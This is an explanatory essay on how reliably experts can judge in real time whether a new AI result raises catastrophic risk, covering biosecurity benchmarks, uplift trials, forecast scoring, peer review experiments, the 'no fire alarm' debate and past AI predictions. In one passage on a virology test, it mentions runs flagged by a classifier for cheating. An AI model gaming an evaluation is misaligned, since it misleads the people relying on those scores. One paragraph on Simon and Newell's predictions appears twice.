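# How reliably experts can judge in real time whether an AI result changes the risk picture

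## What experts are asked to judge, and how the judgement is scored

AI systems keep producing unprecedented results, such as test scores, mathematical proofs, trial outcomes and sometimes accidents. Within days of such a result, officials, journalists and developers ask specialists whether it makes serious harm more likely and whether anyone should act. The specialists' answer is a real-time judgement because they give it before anyone can see the consequences. It concerns the risk picture, meaning the current estimate of which serious harms are possible, how likely they are and how soon they could happen.

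In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's model o3 matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI reached that level, which most participants expected only after 2030. Specialists now had to say whether an epidemic really had become more likely. To answer, they had to settle four things:

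- Is the result real?
- What ability does it show?
- Does that ability carry over from the test to the world?
- Does it change the probability or the timing of a harm?

### Four questions, four ways to be wrong

A high score can mislead because the model may have seen the questions during training, looked up the answers, or been lucky on a short test. Developers can guard against this. For a virology test described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used 350 held-out questions that a model could not have learned in training, blocked certain websites, and had staff review every run that an automatic classifier flagged for cheating. Many tests are not run this carefully. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates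 or statistical tests for comparing results, so for most of them a reader cannot easily tell a small lead from noise.

Even if a score is sound, someone still has to say what it measures. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one check. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If they don't, the tests may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows its problems from a calculator-free exam. The numbers in those problems were chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score does not predict performance on large numbers.

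Similar tests can also give different results. Every model that OpenAI reported on beat the average human baseline of 40% on the virology questions, but none reached the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about repairing faulty lab protocols. An expert who concluded from the virology scores that AI now troubleshoots biology like a specialist would have been overgeneralising.

Checking whether an ability carries over to the world is harder, because it takes an experiment with people. The usual design is an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.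 There was no detectable benefit on the main measure, though the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

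Nobody yet has a general rule for predicting laboratory skill from a biology benchmark score. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) announced a review that is mostly about the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. A month later, the UVA School of Data Science reported in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) that Turner and colleagues had received a grant to study the link.

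Estimating the harm itself still depends on expert judgement, because even perfect knowledge of how much AI helps a novice would not show how many people would try, what else would stop them or how much damage would follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says a direct mapping from capability to risk would be desirable, but uses expert estimates to fill the gap. The experts estimate each number alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already tried a similar approach with scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and presented it as a preliminary demonstration.

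Being right at one step does little to prevent an error at the next. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the novice trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. This panel overestimated how much AI would help beginners at the bench, while another panel in the same field had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on paper. The first error is about what a capability does in practice, and the second is about how fast capabilities advance. If one expert makes both, they can cancel out and leave a risk estimate that looks sensible. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of intelligence warnings, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that people who judge a warning by the outcome forget that one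 can be right for the wrong reasons.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather forecasters developed most of the vocabulary for scoring such judgements. A hit is an important AI result that the expert flags as important, a miss is an important result that the expert doesn't flag, and a false alarm is an unimportant result that the expert flags. Recall is the share of important results that the expert flagged, and precision is the share of flagged results that were important. The World Meteorological Organization's verification guide, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, gives the example of an invented year in which it rains on 105 days. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them, so recall is 82/105, or 78%, and precision is 82/120, or 68%.

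Rain is common, which makes forecasters look better. Important AI results are presumably much rarer, and precision depends strongly on their share of all results (the base rate). In a made-up example, 4 of a year's 200 AI results matter, and a panel of experts flags 75% of those 4 and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 196.

| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | about 20 | about 23 |
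| Not flagged | 1 | about 176 | about 177 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The panel raises about 23 flags and 3 of them are right, a precision of 13%. Roughly seven flags in eight are false alarms, even though the panel caught three of the four results that mattered and correctly ignored nine in ten of those that didn't. With recall *r*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of unimportant results flagged by mistake, the general formula is

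precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching all 4 important results would raise the panel's precision only to 17%, whereas cutting its mistaken flags from 10% to 2% of the unimportant results instead would raise it to 43%.

Accuracy is a poor measure because this panel is right about 90% of the time, while a panel that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time and miss every result that matters. Recall alone is no better, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging every result. Flags with a precision of 13% are still informative, because a flag raises the chance that a result matters from 2% to 13%, and the chance for an unflagged result falls below 1%. Whether 13% is high enough to justify a response depends on how burdensome the response would be.

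### Probabilities and the Brier score

Experts often give a probability instead of a yes or no. Their answers can then be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they rate at 20% should occur. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports 85 forecasts by a poorly calibrated forecaster. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

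Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. In its common form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Say an expert is 80% confident that a new result will hold up when outsiders repeat the test:

- It holds up: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- It does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

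Experts worsen their expected score if they state more confidence than they have. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, if an expert's real belief is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while claiming certainty gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and lower scores are better.

However, an expert who gave each of the 200 results a 2% chance of mattering, which is the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which results matter. The expert's Brier score would be about 0.02, which looks very good. WMO warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. A fair test compares the expert with someone who always gives the base rate.

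### Why the truth is hard to establish

All these scores depend on someone deciding afterwards which results mattered. A weather service can check its forecasts against rain gauges, but there is no such instrument for AI results. The first difficulty is that the worst harms are rare.

The two estimates of yearly epidemic risk in the opening case were 0.3% and 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 97% chance of happening under the lower estimate and an 86% chance under the higher one. Such a period would barely favour the lower estimate, even though the whole dispute is about the fivefold difference between the two. The Brier score would barely separate them either. If 0.3% were correct, a forecast of 1.5% would worsen the expected yearly score by (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.00014. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 remark by Nassim Taleb and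 Philip Tetlock that nobody had yet designed a tournament able to assess probabilities below 1%.

Researchers have tried to get around this problem. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated worlds a thousand times from the same starting point to find the true probability of each rare event. In one simulation, a city game, all 24 language models tested overestimated the chance of rare events. Their average estimates ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true probabilities averaged 1.5%. This method requires a world that can be rerun, and the results are not direct evidence about human experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament that scored people on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. This scoring can be done immediately, but it tests how well people know their colleagues' opinions, and a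 whole field can share a wrong opinion.

A warning can also prevent the event that would have shown it was right. If developers respond to a virology score with better safeguards and no epidemic follows, the warning may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the developers had done nothing, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Ikani quotes a line from earlier work on intelligence: "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". This makes warnings difficult to score, and it also gives an excuse to anyone whose warning came to nothing, because they can say that it worked.

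Scoring people only after a disaster creates the opposite bias. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always predicted values far too high. Across 10,000 simulated cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But in the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). Praise for predicting the last catastrophe may therefore go to somebody who predicts one every year. Blame can also be misdirected. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

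Memory is also unreliable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who know how an event turned out overestimate what they would have known without that knowledge. Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 participants, and failures in 2024 and 2025. Whether or not the effect holds up, an expert's recollection of having seen something coming is weak evidence compared with a dated, written probability.

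The verdict on an expert's judgement also depends on when the judgement is scored. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that many events have no scheduled date. A warning without a deadline can stay unresolved indefinitely. In the virology case, the verdict shifted within months. An expert who had said in April 2025 that chatbots would soon help novices in the laboratory looked wrong in February 2026, when the trial results came out. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and concluded that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They suggest that a new trial could find a larger effect. The expert now looks less wrong, but only a repeat of the trial would settle the question.

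### Forecasting a result and judging one that has arrived

People who are good at predicting what AI will do next are not necessarily good at judging what it means for risk. Anyone can check a forecast against the actual score or trial outcome, often within months. Judging a result that has already arrived means revising an estimate of harm, and there may never be an outcome to check that estimate against.

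Parry and colleagues asked the same people to forecast the trial's outcome and to judge what it meant for the risk of an outbreak. Superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) came closest on the outcome, with a median of 16% for the AI group. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off at 40%, although the groups were small and the gaps between them noisy. Three months later the researchers revealed the outcome and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Each of them has a score for the trial forecast, but nobody can yet say which of them correctly judged what the trial meant for the risk of an outbreak.

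## Whether importance can be recognised at the time: arguments and archives

More data might eventually show who read the novice trial correctly, but the philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that no amount of information available at the time can show whether an event is important. Historians call an event important because of what came after it, which people living through it don't yet know.

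Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything about the present and the past and can analyse it without limit. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and colleagues use the storming of the Bastille in July 1789 to show why even this chronicler could miss an event's importance. To see the importance of that day, the chronicler would have had to predict the whole French Revolution and how it would change what people meant by sovereignty. Later historians also choose what to care about according to the concerns of their own time, which the chronicler cannot know.

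This argument rules out certainty, but a chronicler could still make good guesses. Risi and colleagues mention special relativity, the moon landing, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the structure of DNA, which people considered historic at the time and still do. However, this list includes only judgements that lasted. The researchers also found more than 100 uses of "historic moment" a month in a web search, and historians will presumably forget most of those moments. A fair test needs a complete set of events, including dull ones, each judged at the time and again decades later.

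### Two million diplomatic cables

The US State Department's archive comes close to such a set. Risi and colleagues took 1,952,029 cables that diplomats and officials sent between 1973, when the department began storing them electronically, and 1979. Decades later, historians selected 1,723 of these cables, or about one in 1,133, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of the country's foreign policy.

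Nobody had asked the diplomats to rate their cables, so the researchers inferred a rating from each cable's labels. Two historians read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 labels that seemed to show how important the author thought the contents were. Each cable's score was the sum of the points for its labels. A cable gained points if its author had classified it as secret, restricted it to named readers or added the word "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see it. It lost points for tags that marked routine administration.

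The scores did carry information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables dealt with major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. To measure how well the scores picked out the historians' choices, the researchers used F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 for a perfect set of flags and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. The best F1 the scores could reach was 0.86 in a balanced sample, with one unselected cable for every selected one. It fell to 0.33 with 50 unselected cables for each selected one, 0.24 with 100, and 0.05 in the full archive.

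The diplomats' labels were equally good in all four samples, and only the base rate changed. For example, an observer who catches 86% of the selected cables and wrongly flags 14% of the others has an F1 of 0.86 in the balanced sample. In the full archive, the same observer would have about 1,480 hits and 273,000 false alarms. Experts who do well at telling a famous breakthrough from a forgotten one may therefore be of little use when they have to judge everything that comes out in a year. Even so, an F1 of 0.05 is more than twenty times the score from flagging every cable.

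Risi and colleagues then approximated Danto's chronicler with a machine learning model. They trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978, using the text, thousands of other features and the historians' choices, and tested it on the cables of 1979. The historians had selected 168 of that year's 321,654 cables.

| 1979 cables | Diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
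| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |

The historians selected only 0.05% of the 1979 cables. Cables with a high score based on the diplomats' labels were about 40 times as likely as the average cable to be selected, and cables flagged by the model were about 260 times as likely. Each method still missed more than four-fifths of the historians' selection. The historians chose three of the 32 cables that both methods flagged, which is no better than the rate for all the cables the model flagged, although three is too few to conclude much.

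Of the cables the historians selected, one that the model ranked among the lowest was part of a review of a policy against hiring gay people. The cable's author had filed it as administrative and left it unclassified. Historians value it now because of what later happened to gay rights, which is the kind of information Danto said the chronicler would lack.

The study uses cables as a proxy for events, but a long negotiation might produce dozens of cables, of which historians print only a few. When the researchers read all 200 cables the model had flagged, 83 of the 173 false alarms covered the same subjects as the hits. Counting those as hits would raise the model's precision to 55% and, by the researchers' estimate, its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. The study also treats the historians' selection as correct, although they probably did not read two million cables, and nobody has measured how far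 a second group of historians would agree with them.

The labels are probably the weakest point. Diplomats mark a cable secret or urgent because of who should read it and how soon, and they may have no opinion about its importance in thirty years. The 2.2% precision therefore probably understates how well they could have judged importance if asked directly. An expert assessing an AI result also faces a narrower question, whether a particular harm has become more likely, and doesn't need to guess what will interest later generations.

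### Reviewers of machine learning research

Conference reviewers are asked directly to judge the importance of new papers. In 2014 the two programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were the same. A different committee would have changed about half the programme, whereas committees choosing at random would have changed about three-quarters of it. The sample was small, so the share of accepted papers that would survive a second review could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 64%.

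Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual taste. After they corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with how often other researchers had cited each paper seven years later. Citations are a crude measure of influence, but the reviewers could not have known them. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken the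 correlation. But reviewers also rejected a paper that later collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

A high-quality paper can still be unimportant, so the reviewers had also answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether each paper could have a major impact, which is close to what journalists and officials ask about AI results. Among accepted papers, these answers correlated with later citations at 0.16, accounting for less than 3% of the variation. The two committees' answers correlated with each other at only 0.27. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25, perhaps because clear writing both makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations.

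The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The committees agreed much less on which papers to highlight. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common, when chance would have produced about one. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, the closest thing to a warning in the experiment. The committees flagged 23 and 22 papers, again with only three in common.

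Specialists made these judgements about work in their own field that they had read closely. The highlighted papers are an imperfect comparison because the organisers also considered what would interest a broad audience. Beygelzimer and colleagues also say that reviewers were unsure what deserved an ethics flag, but experts asked about an AI result often have even less guidance. If one panel singles out a result as exceptional or worrying, it would be unwise to assume that a second, equally qualified panel would do the same.

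### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Disagreement among experts matters more if everybody is waiting for them to agree. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that experts would never agree in time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Some researchers had proposed leaving the safety problems of AGI until it was closer, and Yudkowsky replied that they were relying on a signal that would not arrive.

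The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish, which makes people act calm while they watch everyone else act calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

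Yudkowsky gives five reasons not to wait for such an alarm:

1. A distant danger can justify work today. If astronomers saw aliens on course to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. (The example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.)
2. Inventions tend to look decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.
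3. The date of an invention depends on what the leading team knows. Other researchers don't know it, so their feeling that the goal is far away is weak evidence.
4. Researchers judge difficulty by their current tools. In machine learning, a single graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.
5. Confident predictions of slow progress often have no model behind them. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that AI certainly would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

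Katja Grace and colleagues' 2017 survey of 352 machine learning researchers is further evidence for the last point. One group was asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Another group was asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave the same chance within 44 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had already answered questions about particular occupations, so the order of the questions may explain much of the gap.

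Yudkowsky accepts that there will be warning signs, but expects people always to be able to explain them away. AI tends to succeed first at the tasks whose difficulty people have most overestimated, so people can take each success as evidence that the task was easy. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the program AlphaGo's success at Go seemed more informative about general methods, but he adds that one would need the histories of a thousand Earths to establish whether such a win reliably comes ten years before AGI. Danto's problem applies here too, and there are no earlier examples from which to take a base rate.

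### Grace's reply

Four years later, Grace (2021) answered in *Beyond fire alarms* that people rarely escape danger in the way the essay describes, even in fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person sitting among actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. Real alarms help in more ordinary ways, by waking people who are asleep, making a noise that nobody wants to sit through, and giving nervous people an impersonal reason to give for leaving. In schools and offices, they also mean that someone in authority wants the building empty.

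According to Grace, societies have often acted on risks without everyone ever agreeing about them. A few biologists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, and their concern led to a safety conference at Asilomar while other scientists still objected. Smaller groups had been investigating whether chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer for some time before a 1976 report found strong support for the theory and several countries banned the chemicals. In Grace's account, one person voices a mild worry, others respond, somebody investigates, and concern either grows or fades. Grace argues that embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

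She also doubts the usual interpretation of the smoke experiment. Participants who stayed in the room told the psychologists they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam. They were correct, since there was no fire, and the participants who were alone may have overreacted. A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms* makes the best case for the other side, which is that if most dangers come without an alarm, people have no way to agree that it is time to act, and that is a reason to worry.

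Both writers think that fear of embarrassment makes people too cautious about raising concerns. They disagree about whether a gradual build-up of concern is fast enough, and Grace concedes that it is not obviously adequate. Her most practical observation is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance what will set off the alarm and what everyone must then do, so that nobody has to show fear by proposing that response during an emergency.

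### Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1940

Two of the essay's historical examples come from nuclear physics. One is Fermi's doubts, and the other is a 1933 remark by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who called the idea of using atomic energy "moonshine". Yudkowsky treats the remark as a case of mistaking the limits of current tools for the limits of the future. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects what physicists wrote and said at the time, so readers can check both examples.

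Rutherford's remark was more careful than people tend to remember. He limited it to what could be done "with the means at present at our disposal", and he was right about those means, which were accelerators that used far more energy than they released. Nobody had yet discovered fission, and by January 1936 he was telling an audience that neutrons opened new possibilities. He was also reacting to thirty years of false alarms. In 1903 newspapers had claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, and in 1933 a headline announced that science was ready to harness the atom's "vast force".

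The discovery of fission itself supports the essay. Fermi's group in Rome started bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, and for four years some of the world's best physicists misread the crucial evidence, believing that the products were new elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one product was barium, an atom not much more than half as heavy as uranium, which meant that the uranium had split. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls the result totally unexpected.

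Once physicists understood fission, they quickly recognised its importance. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts in the most energetic chemical reactions. On 25 January 1939 John Dunning of Columbia University confirmed the effect and wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Two days later he recorded that his group had agreed to keep quiet because of the international implications. The physicist Leo Szilard wrote to a banker on 25 January about "a very sensational new development", in a letter quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible, but he changed his mind when he saw the measurements a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs.

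These reactions were widely shared. In *Nuclear Fission* (1940), an article in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, a physicist remarks that it normally takes ten to fifty years to tell which of a year's developments was the most important, but that for 1939 many had felt fairly sure since the first few weeks. The article appeared in April 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb, so hindsight about the bomb cannot have influenced it.

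Physicists disagreed about whether anybody could build a weapon. That depended first on whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others and keep the reaction going. Around the beginning of February, Szilard asked Fermi to keep the research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction too unlikely. By March, experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and Fermi agreed to delay publication. The 90% confidence that Yudkowsky attributes to him would still have left a 10% chance of a chain reaction, which is high for something that could lead to such a weapon.

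The next obstacle was obtaining enough uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The physicist Niels Bohr had argued that only this isotope splits readily with slow neutrons. In April 1939 he told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough of it was out of the question: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." He was roughly right about the effort, as the American project eventually cost two billion dollars, but he was wrong to assume that no country would make it. At a meeting in Washington later that April, physicists agreed that an explosion would not destroy the world but were divided on whether a bomb was practical.

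Governments were divided too. On 22 April 1939, a French team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split atom. Within days, two German chemists had written to their war office about explosives, and British ministers were trying to buy uranium. Yet Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, believed that a bomb could not be made, and by the autumn the British research was at risk of being abandoned. In the United States, the Navy offered $1,500 for research in the spring, and the military provided $6,000 in early 1940.

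Physicists recognised the importance of fission more than six years before Hiroshima, and newspapers reported it. This contradicts the strongest reading of the essay, on which even experts cannot tell that something momentous is happening until it is almost over. The case does support the narrower claim that no sign makes everybody agree that it is time to act. Concern rose with each new measurement, much as Grace describes, but stalled whenever the practical difficulties looked too great. But fission is a poor guide to the typical discovery. People study it because it turned out to matter, and it was unusually easy to judge because the energy release was enormous and measurable and physicists knew which number they had to find next.

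Their worst error was about how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Many had assumed it would take tons, until Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham in the spring of 1940 that a few kilograms would be enough. That calculation revived the British project and helped revive the American one. Frisch had been among the first to understand fission, but in early 1939 he had dismissed a colleague's suggestion of a chain reaction because natural uranium deposits still existed.

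## Past predictions of AI milestones

The physicists of 1939 were assessing a result they already had, while AI researchers have left a longer record of predicting when results will come. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to check some of the predictions. Most are about capabilities, such as winning at chess or proving theorems, so they can show whether experts misjudge how fast AI improves, but not whether they misjudge how an improvement changes real-world risk.

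### Simon and Dreyfus

In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. They thought machines would soon solve many other kinds of problems. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would discover and prove an important new theorem.

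In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) notes that the strongest chess programs of 1968 played well below master level. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. The theorem arguably came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. In 1965 Simon made a broader prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sixty years later, they still can't.

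Simon and Newell were right that their program's proofs were real, but they overestimated how far its ability would carry over to other problems. The program searched through short chains of logical steps. In chess or research mathematics, the number of possible chains grows so quickly that this kind of search soon becomes impractical.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became famous for the opposite mistake. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he mocked existing chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. He argued that good players see at once which part of the board matters, whereas a computer has to count through the possibilities. Two years later, the MIT program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. He replied that he had only described existing programs and never said that computers could not play chess.

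Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play, but Deep Blue won mostly by searching about 200 million positions a second. Like Rutherford's remark about atomic energy, Dreyfus's criticism was a fair description of the methods of its time but a poor guide to what later machines could do. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined his criticism and four other well-known cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

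### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Predictions that are famous because they failed are a poor sample. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a larger one in *How We're Predicting AI*. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered 257 published predictions about AI, going back to 1950. From these, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year, as close as they could get to the predictor's middle estimate.

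Armstrong and Sotala reported that more than a third of predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, the most common range. This range invites suspicion because it is near enough to make the subject exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed, which suggests that expertise did not improve the predictions.

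However, the comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not record who was an expert. She attributed the finding to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction leaves open whether experts did better than other people. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years does not depend on the faulty comparison.

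Another weakness of the collection is that people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in a century. A survey can reach both groups. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts that in 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series, and most of them expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more. It had not arrived by 2022, so most of Michie's audience was much closer than the prediction *Life* attributed to Minsky.

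Survey results also depend on who is asked. In a later poll described in the same paper, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the groups specialising in AGI gave the earliest dates. People who expect a technology soon are presumably more likely to choose it as a career, so the specialists' earlier dates could reflect either better knowledge or a belief they already held when they entered the field.

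### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest surveys of this kind, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The first two rounds drew on two conferences and the 2023 round on six venues. In the 2016 round, respondents gave a much later date for automating every occupation than for machines that can do every task, and the later rounds repeated both questions. The last two columns give the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

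| Round | Responses | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | about 2060 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to perform every task hardly moved for six years. A 2019 survey by another team, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also arrived at 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) then reported that the date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between them. This suggests that researchers change their minds when striking results arrive, although part of the change could come from asking different people, since the 2023 round covered a wider range of venues.

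The 2019 team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. Their forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance. In the full 2019 survey, forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier. Researchers apparently could see AI improving at particular tasks without concluding that it was getting closer to doing all of them.

The gap between the two columns of dates is larger than any change between rounds. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the difference in wording is the likely explanation. AI Impacts notes that the two questions have always produced very different answers.

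A smaller change of wording also affects forecasts. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the researchers asked some people for the year when an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, so a person with a settled view should give matching answers. But people asked for probabilities tend to imply later dates.

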